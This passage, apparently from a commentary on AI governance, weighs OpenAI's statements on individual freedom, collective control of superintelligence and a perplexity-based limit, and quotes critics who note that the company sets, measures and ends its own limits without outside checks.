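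Individual freedom and collective control depend on each other. If people lost control of AI altogether, the programmer's freedom to choose how ChatGPT behaves would be worth very little. OpenAI said in November that it wants to preserve "individual agency" and freedom alongside humanity's control. In June, Altman and Pachocki had likewise aimed both to empower people broadly and to keep powerful systems under human control.

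People also need a way to exercise collective control. According to Constantin, OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't say what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Faisal adds that Altman and Brockman don't mention government involvement, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published detailed proposals for legislation on the same day.

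Their suggested measure, perplexity, would also leave a lot up to the companies. Faisal notes that Pachocki, who first proposed it, admits perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, called the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, because limits that loosen whenever developers show adequate safeguards don't restrict much unless someone independent can reject the evidence. But he is too dismissive of OpenAI's intentions. The company paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

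However, OpenAI imposed that pause on itself and decided when to end it. If the leading companies agreed on limits in the same way, the programmer would have no vote on those limits and no competitor to switch to.
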